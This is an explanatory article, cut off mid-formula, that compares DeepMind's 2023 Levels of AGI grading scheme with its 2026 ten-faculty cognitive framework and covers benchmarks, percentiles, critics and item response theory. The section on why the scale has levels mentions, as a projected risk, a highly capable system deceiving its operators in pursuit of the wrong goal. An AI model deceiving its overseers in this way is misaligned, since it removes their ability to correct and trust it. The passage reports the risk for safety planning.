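# DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework for AGI and its earlier Levels of AGI

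## The two papers and how they are connected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. That definition is too loose to settle whether a given system qualifies, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tried to make it more precise in two papers. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, November 2023) grades AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It adds a separate scale for how a person and an AI share control of a task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system with people on each.

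In a separate 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues build on the aims of the 2023 scheme and add a method of measurement that it lacked, but they assign no levels. The five grades, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", are found only in the 2023 scheme.

### AGI, benchmarks and percentiles

The term AGI is older than either paper. Burnell and colleagues trace it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote both papers, independently came up with the same term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel adopted it as the title of a book. The book's definition is rather different from Gubrud's. It requires a system to have some self-understanding, some self-control, and the ability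 to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built.

Definitions of AGI have multiplied since, and the nine that Morris and colleagues reviewed vary widely. In OpenAI's charter, an AGI is a highly autonomous system that does most work of economic value better than people can. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots of that year were already AGIs because they could be used for so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues place these two definitions three grades apart on their five-grade scale. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about ChatGPT in 2023 and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

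A benchmark is one way to make such disputes less about words. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare different systems on the same tasks. The scores need careful interpretation because they can depend on the test set-up as well as the model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the goal without instructions in words. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

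A score of 62.7% also doesn't show whether people find the tasks easy. That requires a human baseline, which is the scores of a sample of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had one and found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the test's stages. ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score on this benchmark as proof of AGI, since one benchmark covers only part of what people can do.

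Both DeepMind papers turn comparisons of this kind into percentiles. A percentile is a rank within a group:

percentile = 100 × (people the system outscores ÷ people tested)

The two papers use different groups of people to set their percentiles, and much of the difference between the papers follows from that choice. A system that outscores 900 of 1,000 people on a test is at the 90th percentile, and the median person is at the 50th. The percentile depends on who is in the group, so a chess program that beats 99% of all adults might lose to half the members of a chess club. A percentile also shows only rank, so a system can rise from the 50th to the 70th by gaining a few points if most people's scores are close together.

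### Why a laboratory would want an agreed measure

Morris and colleagues give practical reasons for defining levels of AGI. Several companies have made AGI a goal, and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that it "benefits all of humanity". People also make predictions about its effects on jobs and military power, and some researchers treat its arrival as the point at which extreme risks begin. These goals, predictions and risks are hard to discuss if nobody can tell whether a system has reached AGI or is partway there. Morris and colleagues based their approach on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which gave engineers and policymakers a common vocabulary for partial automation. They hoped that levels of AGI would provide a similar vocabulary for comparing models, assessing risks and writing regulation.

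Burnell and colleagues make a similar case two and a half years later, but put more stress on how people misjudge AI in both directions. They argue that without good measurement, people underestimate some of today's AI tools and overhype others, and policymakers have little to base rules on.

The public record supports them. By July 2024 OpenAI had its own scale, and Fortune (2024) pointed out how little it resembled DeepMind's. Both scales had five numbered levels, but there was no way to translate between them. Level 4 meant AI that helps with inventions on OpenAI's scale and performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on DeepMind's. OpenAI also had a level for AI that does the work of a whole organisation, which has no counterpart in DeepMind's scheme.

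In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that there was still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The society lists the Levels of AGI as one of many proposed frameworks, along with Alan Turing's imitation game and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage.

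An obvious worry is that DeepMind is setting a standard for judging its own products. Both teams show some awareness of this. Morris and colleagues wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to help design any benchmark, and Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, but neither paper sets up a body to carry out these requests.

### The documents and their authors

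Morris and colleagues were writing in September 2023 and released a preprint that November, before formal publication. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) presented the scheme in *Position* at the 41st International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, in July 2024. The word "Position" in the title marks a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report experiments. Meredith Ringel Morris is the first of the paper's eight authors and Shane Legg is the last. The others are Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Tris Warkentin.

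They have since revised the text at least once. The current version of the preprint calls the fourth performance level "Exceptional", and a footnote gives its original name, "Virtuoso", which older articles about the scheme use.

The 2026 paper has thirteen authors and is dated 16 March 2026. Google announced it the next day in a blog post by Burnell and Kelly (2026), *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and it went up on the preprint server arXiv in May, so citations may give either month. The same paper is subtitled "A Cognitive Framework" on its title page but referred to as "A Cognitive Taxonomy" in the blog post.

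Morris, Dafoe and Legg co-wrote both papers. Morris led the first and is listed eighth on the second. Legg, who coined the term AGI in 2001, is listed last on both. The other ten people on the 2026 paper, including its lead author, Ryan Burnell, did not work on the first. The 2026 paper cites a DeepMind technical report from January 2026 on "jaggedness", the tendency of AI systems to do well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Morris was the report's first author, and Burnell and Dafoe were among its co-authors. The leaders of the two AGI papers had therefore worked together on uneven capability, which a ten-part profile is good at showing, shortly before the second paper came out.

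### What the 2026 paper takes from the 2023 scheme

Burnell and colleagues discuss the Levels of AGI in a single paragraph of their introduction. After arguing that the field needs precise ways to measure progress, they present the 2023 scheme as "a first step in this direction". They describe it as a series of important stages on the path to general intelligence. They say it treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, and that under it a system should be both highly capable and highly general. They add that human abilities are a key reference point for both capability and generality, but they think the field still lacks a way to find out how far AI systems are from matching those abilities.

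"Continuous" is a slightly generous word for the earlier scheme, which Morris and colleagues called a "two-dimensional, leveled ontology". It consists of numbered steps in two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general ones. Its continuous elements are the percentiles that separate most of the steps and the insistence that AGI is a path with no single endpoint. The description fits the 2026 method better, since a separate percentile on each of ten faculties is continuous and has many dimensions. Burnell and colleagues seem to have picked out the parts of the older scheme that lead toward their own.

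The 2026 paper's paragraph on the earlier framework does not list the levels or mention the autonomy scale. It doesn't criticize either, and nothing elsewhere in the paper withdraws them. The paper leaves unclear whether DeepMind still regards the levels as its official grading of AI.

Morris and colleagues had already pointed to the gap that Burnell and colleagues set out to fill. They wrote, "We do not propose a benchmark in this paper," and listed what a benchmark would have to settle: which tasks make a system general, how many of them it must master, and whether any, such as learning a new skill, are required. Until someone answered those questions, placing a system on the scale was a matter of judgement. Morris and colleagues graded ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as "Emerging", and said that their placing of example systems was approximate.

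They also suggested that a benchmark could borrow task categories from theories of intelligence in psychology, neuroscience, cognitive science and education. But they warned that tests designed for people may lack construct validity when a machine takes them, meaning that the tests may no longer measure the intended ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a quiz on historical events, which tests a person's memory but tests an AI system's ability to search if the system can use the internet during the quiz.

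The 2026 paper develops this suggestion. It draws ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and proposes a three-stage protocol: test the system on tasks for every faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, then work out where the system falls among those people on each faculty. This is a real advance on the 2023 paper because it gives a definite list of what general intelligence includes and a way of scoring it.

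As of March 2026, DeepMind's cognitive framework was a procedure for building a benchmark of AGI, not a finished test. Burnell and colleagues score no actual AI systems, and the three profiles they print are of hypothetical ones. They judge existing benchmarks insufficient. Many of the better ones are public, so a system may have seen the answers in training, and coverage is thin for metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind responded with a contest, announced by Burnell and Kelly, on Kaggle, an online platform for data-science competitions. It offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions such as planning.

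### How press accounts run the two together

The full text of the 2026 paper contains neither the five levels nor the autonomy levels described in Greek technology coverage of it, even in the long appendix that breaks the ten faculties into abilities. Autonomy comes up only once, in the quotation from Goertzel's book. DeepMind's announcement of the paper doesn't include any levels either. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr credits the earlier paper in its account.

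Burnell and colleagues illustrate possible profiles with three systems: one that falls below the human median on at least one faculty, one that beats the median on all ten, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. They give these examples no names or numbers and present them as only some of the many profiles possible. They also compare systems with a different group of people than the 2023 scheme, which used adults who already had the skill in question. A hurried reader could still mistake the examples for a shortened version of the 2023 levels, because "Competent" and "Exceptional" also begin at the 50th and 99th percentiles.

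## The five performance levels and the narrow-general grid

The 2023 scheme is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, such as playing chess. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues filled in the grid with examples from the time of writing:

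| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software; compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; detectors of abusive comments; systems that answer questions about pictures; the best language models on some tasks | None in 2023 |
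| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold; AlphaZero; Stockfish | None in 2023; a system here would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

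Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where software hands out small jobs to people. It counts as general because it can handle almost any task, and as Level 0 because people supply the intelligence. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat human champions at chess and Go but are one level below the top, probably because each lost a game in its winning match, while no person can now expect to beat AlphaZero or Stockfish.

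By 2023, narrow systems had reached all five levels. At the highest, AlphaFold could predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists. General systems had reached only Level 1. AI's place on the grid therefore depended on whether one judged it by its best results or by its breadth.

Percentiles define only Levels 2 to 4. Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person, and Level 5 compares it with everyone. This leaves a gap between Levels 1 and 2. A translation program might be far better than someone who knows no French but still worse than the median French speaker. It would presumably stay at Level 1 (Emerging), along with programs that barely beat the person who knows no French.

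Level 5 differs from the lower levels in breadth as well as skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that a general system at this level might do things that people can't do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. These tasks would count as superhuman by definition because no person can perform them.

### How a system earns its level

A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. It stays at that level even if it does better on some tasks and worse on a few.

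Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system is Expert on 30 of them, Competent on 55 and Emerging on 15. It is at least Competent on 85 tasks, so it would be a Competent AGI if 85% counts as "most", but Morris and colleagues don't specify the share required. A system that is Superhuman on 40 tasks and Emerging on the other 60 would be only an Emerging AGI. It would have to be at least Competent on most tasks to be rated higher, and excelling at some can't make up for weakness in many others.

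Morris and colleagues applied the rule to the leading language models of September 2023, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. They judged these models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. So they classed the models overall as Emerging AGIs, which would become Competent AGIs only when they reached the Competent level on a broader set of tasks. Language models therefore appear twice on the grid, at Level 1 as general systems and at Level 2 in the narrow column for the tasks they did well.

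A single grade doesn't show this mixture. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers describe the mixture in model cards, which document a model's uses and limits. They also point out that the order in which a system acquires its skills could matter for safety, since a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning may be dangerous. Two Emerging AGIs could differ in this respect and still get the same grade.

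Their other worked case is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They estimated that it was an Expert Narrow AI because its pictures were better than most people could draw. It couldn't be Exceptional because it made obvious mistakes, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers and illegible text. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users lacked the skill to word requests that produced good pictures. As evidence, Morris and colleagues cite user studies and the online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sold their prompts to others.

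The same program could get two grades depending on who was using it. The grid records the higher one, which describes what the system can do when used skillfully. Someone deciding whether to give the program to a whole office would care more about the lower one. Morris and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use, which would bring the two grades closer together.

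The reasoning for DALL-E 2's "Expert" grade is also looser than the grid's definition, which requires beating 90% of skilled adults. For pictures, skilled adults would presumably be people who can draw. Morris and colleagues instead compare DALL-E 2 with "most people", which is a much easier test because most people draw badly. DALL-E 2 may have deserved its grade, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

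### Why a ladder and not a finish line

Morris and colleagues modeled their scheme on the self-driving levels from SAE International, an association of engineers. Those levels run from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. The AGI scale uses the same numbers, but its performance levels describe only how good a system is, while SAE's describe how the driver and the car divide the work. Morris and colleagues put that division on a separate scale of autonomy. They say a car at SAE's Level 5 would probably be a Narrow AI at Level 4 or 5 on their performance scale.

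Like the levels used for self-driving cars, the AGI levels name the stages along the way. With a single threshold, a system that can do a tenth of what people do and one that can do nine-tenths are both "not AGI". Levels distinguish the two and let people say which stage they are worried about. Morris and colleagues expect Emerging and Competent systems to cause trouble by getting tasks wrong. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could replace many workers. Most of the extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, arise at Exceptional and above. Someone who waited for a single announcement that AGI had arrived could miss the earlier problems or prepare too late for the later ones.

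Morris and colleagues warn that progress from one performance level to the next may be uneven, and that a system which learns how to learn new skills may reach the next level particularly fast.

Criticism of SAE's levels of driving automation may also apply to levels of AGI. Hopkins and Schwanen, who studied the SAE levels as transport policy, argued that an apparently technical vocabulary had promoted one vision of the future of transport, led by experts and centred on automation. A numbered scale with full automation at the top makes full automation look like the goal and leaves out alternatives such as better buses. The AGI grid similarly has superintelligence in its last cell. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) draw on Hopkins and Schwanen's work to ask whether levels of AGI might narrow people's ideas about AI in the same way, though they don't show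 that this has happened.

### "Virtuoso" becomes "Exceptional"

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" from the paper's first release on 4 November 2023 through the 2024 conference version. Morris and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional" in the fifth version of the preprint, dated 24 September 2025. The threshold stayed at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

The new name had already appeared in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), DeepMind's long plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Its thirty authors include Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who also worked on the 2023 levels. The only reason given for the change, in a footnote, is that "Exceptional" better captures the level of capability.

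The plan is also the clearest case of DeepMind applying the levels in practice. Shah and colleagues chose to plan for an Exceptional AGI, and that choice set the plan's scope. The plan covers systems that converse, act as agents, reason and form new concepts, along with some ways AI might help to improve AI. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence, one level up, for future work.

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to Level 4 even though they see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level. They justify this with an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general capability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as the computing power and research effort behind AI grow fairly gradually. Developers could then test their safety methods on each generation of systems and adjust them before the next. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, and Shah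 and colleagues think it plausible that AI could greatly speed up its own development. If so, the time between Level 4 and Level 5 could be short, and developers would soon need a further plan for superintelligence.

Shah and colleagues say, however, that they picked this level "for illustrative purposes", because different harms depend on different capabilities and no single level marks the point where all the harms begin. The plan's safety measures can apply without DeepMind certifying a model as an Exceptional AGI. For deliberate misuse, the trigger is a set of tests for specific dangerous capabilities, each with its own threshold, under a separate policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. A model could cross one of those thresholds while still mediocre at most other things.

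DeepMind's announcement of the plan, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses the term AGI more loosely, for AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. That is closer to Competent than to Exceptional on the grid. The announcement refers readers to the Levels of AGI for a way to classify systems and assess risks, but doesn't say which level its own description matches.

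### A scale without a test

Morris and colleagues deliberately didn't specify a benchmark, a list of tasks or the share of tasks a system must pass, partly because they considered the job immensely complex. They wanted any future benchmark to be a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Adding tasks would also make it harder for developers to prepare a system for the test. They wanted some tasks to be open-ended or interactive, even if people had to judge the results, because they suspected that such tasks would resemble real work more closely than the usual AI tests or adapted intelligence tests. But open-ended tasks take a lot of work to score, and the percentile thresholds require scores from a large number of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues don't explain how to collect those scores.

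### How people received the levels

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 348*, nine days after it appeared (Clark, 2023). He hoped that people who needed a definition of AGI for policy could point to this one and move on to larger questions, such as what to do about AGI. He liked it because its baseline was rough human performance, which can be measured. But nobody had yet measured it for this purpose, so a regulator would have had no means of applying a 2023 law that referred to "Competent AGI".

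*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a 2024 Scientific American article, noted the same gap, reporting that the scheme didn't specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish how skilled people are. Meredith Ringel Morris told the magazine that people appreciated having "a very practical, empirical definition", and that finding the right tasks for comparing people and machines was still an active area of research. With this reply, she conceded most of the criticism. The definition is empirical because evidence could settle whether a system meets it, but the tests needed to produce that evidence didn't exist.

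Other researchers whom Scientific American interviewed had doubts that a list of tasks wouldn't resolve. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that we can infer a lot about what else a person can do from their score on a school or bar exam. A machine with the same score may have learned the answers from its training data and be unable to do those other things. This is a serious problem for any scheme based on percentiles, because a lawyer and a language model that both score at the 90th percentile on a test may not have the same abilities beyond it. Morris and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and insisted that benchmark designers check whether human tests suit machines.

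Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the idea of general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argued that different problems require different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. This objection is less of a problem for the grid than for some definitions of AGI, because the grid is based on how many tasks a system does well, whether or not one underlying quality explains them all. But if Gopnik is right, there is no natural set of tasks for a benchmark to cover, so whoever picks the tasks decides what "general" means.

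Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar point about values. One of them, Andrew Smart, worked at Google Research, so the criticism came partly from within DeepMind's parent company. The levels are meant to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one vocabulary is best for all three. A scale for assessing risk has to reflect a view about which risks matter most, such as whether harms AI is causing now should count for more than possible catastrophes. They find such a view implicit in the 2023 paper. Morris and colleagues had rejected a rival definition, which would test whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it might encourage people to build unsafe systems. Avoiding that danger was therefore one of their aims, though they hadn't listed it.

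DeepMind's later practice somewhat supports this criticism. Shah and colleagues used the levels to describe the scope of their plan for managing risks, but relied on separate tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when to act.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who has written a short book on AGI, goes further and would drop the term. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), he asks what would count as thinking, how much training or prompting a system may have, and how fast and cheap it must be. DALL-E 2's two grades show that the question about prompting can affect a system's grade. He also objects that people talk about AGI as a single thing that will arrive on a particular date, a habit the performance levels were meant to break.

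Togelius credits the 2023 paper for separating performance from generality, and he counts Legg among the thoughtful people in the field for doing so and for admitting that AGI is very hard to define. Legg kept the term and divided it into levels, whereas Togelius thinks that anyone who admits the difficulty should stop using the term and name the particular capabilities they mean. The grid's narrow column is already specific in this way, because each entry is a system with a definite job, but the general column can't be until someone decides which abilities belong in it.

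## The ten faculties and the cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues chose ten faculties for their 2026 framework that seem important for intelligent behaviour. They drew on decades of research into how people think, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Their hypothesis is that these ten cover what a system needs to be highly capable and highly general. An appendix divides the faculties under 45 headings, many with further subdivisions.

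Burnell and colleagues present the list as a starting point. Cognitive scientists still disagree about much of human thinking, and Burnell and colleagues think some parts of it probably won't matter for machines. Some AI systems also have abilities that people lack, such as generating images directly or perceiving their surroundings by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A taxonomy of human thinking has no obvious place for these abilities.

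### What the faculties cover

The first eight faculties in the table are building blocks. The last two are composites, which draw on several of the others at once.

| Faculty | What it is | Two of its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Recognizing objects; separating the voices in a noisy room |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Writing grammatical sentences; using tools |
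| Attention | Focusing limited resources on part of a scene, a task or a train of thought | Staying focused over time; noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction | Forming concepts; learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Semantic memory (general facts); episodic memory (particular events) |
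| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions and making inferences | Deduction; analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it | Confidence calibration (judging how likely an answer is to be right); noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action toward a goal | Planning; inhibitory control (suppressing a habitual response) |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains | Fluid reasoning (finding patterns and using them on new problems); scientific discovery |
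| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Theory of mind (working out what others believe, want or feel); negotiation |

Most of these abilities are standard topics in psychology, but Burnell and colleagues adapted some of them to machines. People read by sight or touch, while a language model receives text directly, as numbers that represent short strings of characters. Burnell and colleagues therefore treat text as a separate form of perception and compare it to an easier version of reading. They say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

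The DeepMind researchers assess memory by how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They set aside the division into short-term and long-term stores because it describes the human brain and may not apply to AI. They also count forgetting as an ability, since outdated facts take up space and interfere with current ones. On learning, they note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material in their current context. They think a robust system should also retain what it learns after training.

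The generation faculty includes "thought generation", the production of internal thoughts that guide decisions. Burnell and colleagues include it because thinking before answering helps both people and AI systems, but they concede that these thoughts may be impossible to evaluate. Testers can't observe them directly, so they could probably assess this ability only through its effects on other tasks or through the written reasoning that some models produce.

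### Why two faculties are composites

A system could pass separate tests of memory, planning and reasoning but still be unable to use these abilities together. Burnell and colleagues added the two composites to test for this. They describe problem solving as a chain of steps: understanding the problem, retrieving the relevant knowledge, breaking the problem into smaller goals, planning a sequence of actions and carrying it out. A failure at any step can spoil the result. Social situations can also require several faculties at once. To comfort a friend, a person may have to read the friend's expression (perception), remember last week's conversation (memory) and hold back a joke (inhibitory control).

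Including composite faculties makes the ten scores overlap. A system that plans badly will probably score lower on both executive functions, which include planning, and problem solving. Two low scores in a profile may therefore have a single cause, and fixing that cause could raise both.

### Where one faculty ends and another begins

Learning and memory are among the hardest faculties to tell apart. Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge and memory as keeping it, but admit that the two may be difficult to separate in a test. They suggest looking at how a system fails. A system that recalls old facts but can't take in a correction has failed at learning, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has failed at memory. A tester could check for this by teaching the system something new, then asking about it immediately and again much later.

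The cognitive framework also separates choosing an action, which falls under reasoning and planning, from carrying it out, which falls under generation. If an AI assistant booking a flight picks the right one but clicks on the wrong part of the screen, the fault is in generation. If it clicks accurately on a flight that leaves on the wrong day, the fault is probably in reasoning or planning. The customer gets the wrong ticket either way, so a test that checks only the final booking can't show the developer which faculty to improve.

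Working memory is the ability to hold and manipulate information for a purpose, such as rotating a shape in one's mind or keeping track of a sum. Burnell and colleagues put it under executive functions rather than memory because, they say, it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. By that description it is also a composite, even though it belongs to one of the eight building blocks, so the line between blocks and composites is a practical one.

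Other abilities could also fit under a different faculty. Burnell and colleagues place the control of attention under attention, though they say psychologists often treat it as an executive function. They divide language among four faculties: understanding it falls under perception, producing it under generation, and picking up a new language under learning, while the number of languages a system knows depends on its memory. Arithmetic counts as reasoning, but applying mathematics to a problem counts as problem solving.

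These choices affect the results. If a tester moved working memory from executive functions to memory, a system with poor working memory would score lower on memory and higher on executive functions, even though the system had not changed. Profiles from two laboratories are comparable only if both assign tasks to faculties in the same way.

Burnell and colleagues left speed and creativity off the list of faculties. They excluded speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want testers to measure it across all the faculties. They excluded creativity because people disagree about what counts as a good original work, but testers can still measure some of what it requires, such as flexible thinking (under executive functions) and knowledge of the world (under memory).

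### What became of the 2023 suggestions

Morris and colleagues wanted an AGI benchmark to measure language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, the ability to learn new skills, and creativity. The 2026 taxonomy includes all of these except creativity, although few of them are separate faculties. Spatial ability, for example, appears in perception as locating objects, in memory as recalling where they were, and in problem solving as working out how they relate.

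The 2023 paper also stressed metacognition, and gave three kinds of metacognitive task that a benchmark should include: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and theory of mind. The 2026 taxonomy spreads these over three faculties:

- Learning new skills becomes the faculty of learning. Morris and colleagues had mentioned a related sub-skill, choosing a suitable way to learn, and this stays under metacognition.
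- Knowing when to ask for help has no entry of its own, but metacognition contains what it depends on. A system needs to know its limitations and to judge how likely it is to be right, which Morris and colleagues had also named as sub-skills.
- Theory of mind moves to social cognition. Morris and colleagues had pointed out that some researchers already classified it that way.

"Metacognitive" therefore has a narrower meaning in the 2026 paper, where it covers deciding how to study for a skill but not learning the skill itself. An advantage of the new arrangement is that it compares systems with people on each of the three separately, so a system's strength in understanding other people's beliefs can't obscure an inability to learn.

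Asking for help is the ability worst served by the move. A system might accurately estimate that it has a 30% chance of being right and then answer anyway. It would do well on a calibration test, but its user would probably get a wrong answer without a warning.

### Testing a system, step by step

In the first of the protocol's three stages, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for every faculty. Burnell and colleagues set five conditions for these tasks.

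Each task should target a specific ability, so that a low score identifies a particular weakness. This is difficult because almost every task needs several abilities. A test of attention might ask a system to follow one speaker in a noisy recording, but a system with good attention but poor hearing would also fail. A careful tester would add a hearing test without the distraction and compare the results.

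The tasks should be held out, meaning that testers keep them private so developers can't train a system on the answers. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results, since outsiders can't inspect private tasks themselves.

Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks to vary in how difficult people find them, including some that test the limits of human ability and some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Percentiles also require a range of difficulty, because if nearly everyone gets full marks, the test can't distinguish a system at the 60th percentile from one at the 99th.

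Finally, the tasks should vary in structure and format, mixing multiple-choice with open questions, text with images, and single-step with multi-step problems. The wording of a task can affect the score even if the underlying problem stays the same. Burnell and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak as an example. People solved a logic puzzle much more often when it was about permission to do something than when it was about arbitrary symbols, so a tester who used only one version would misjudge how well people reason.

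In the second stage, testers collect the human baseline from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and tools as the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, so if the system has a calculator, the people need one too.

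In the third stage, testers work out the system's percentile on each faculty. The ten results form the cognitive profile, and Burnell and colleagues don't add them up into a single AGI score.

### From task results to a faculty score

To see where a system's memory falls in the human distribution, a tester first needs one memory score for the system and one for each person. The simplest method is to average the results of all the memory tasks, but the average depends heavily on which tasks the tester chose.

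Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) show how much the choice of test can matter in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. On MATH 500, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On a test of writing logical proofs, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively. Someone who used only MATH 500 would have concluded that the three were about equally good. In an average of the two tests, almost all the difference between the models would come from the proof test.

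Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory (IRT) could give sturdier and more informative results. IRT is a standard method for analysing educational tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question, which specialists call an "item". Burnell and colleagues don't choose a particular version, but a widely used one has two parameters for each question:

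P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

P(correct) is the probability that a test-taker answers the question correctly, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and exp is the exponential function. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates people above that ability from people below it. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which applies IRT to 1.7 million student answers, lists guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity as common reasons for low discrimination.

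Suppose a reasoning puzzle has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. For a test-taker with an ability of 1, the formula gives:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-1.5 × (1 - 0))) = 1/(1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82

This test-taker has an 82% chance of solving the puzzle, while one with an ability of -1 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%. A correct answer would then be much weaker evidence of high ability, so IRT would give it less weight, while a simple average would count it the same in both cases.

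Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the analyst has to fix both by convention. A convenient choice for DeepMind would be to set the human sample's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If human ability followed a bell curve, a system with an ability of 1 would outscore about 84% of people, and its profile would show the 84th percentile for that faculty.

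IRT is useful when tests must stay private. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that IRT estimates remain on a common scale even when different models answer different questions. Testers could therefore replace a leaked question, as long as enough of the old questions remained to link the two versions of the test. IRT can also make tests shorter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, they found that about ten questions, chosen to suit the model being tested, were enough to recover its full score. Shorter tests would especially help with the human baseline, because people get tired and have to be paid.

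The two-parameter formula doesn't allow for lucky guesses, which matter in multiple-choice tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out a three-parameter version with a minimum chance of success, c:

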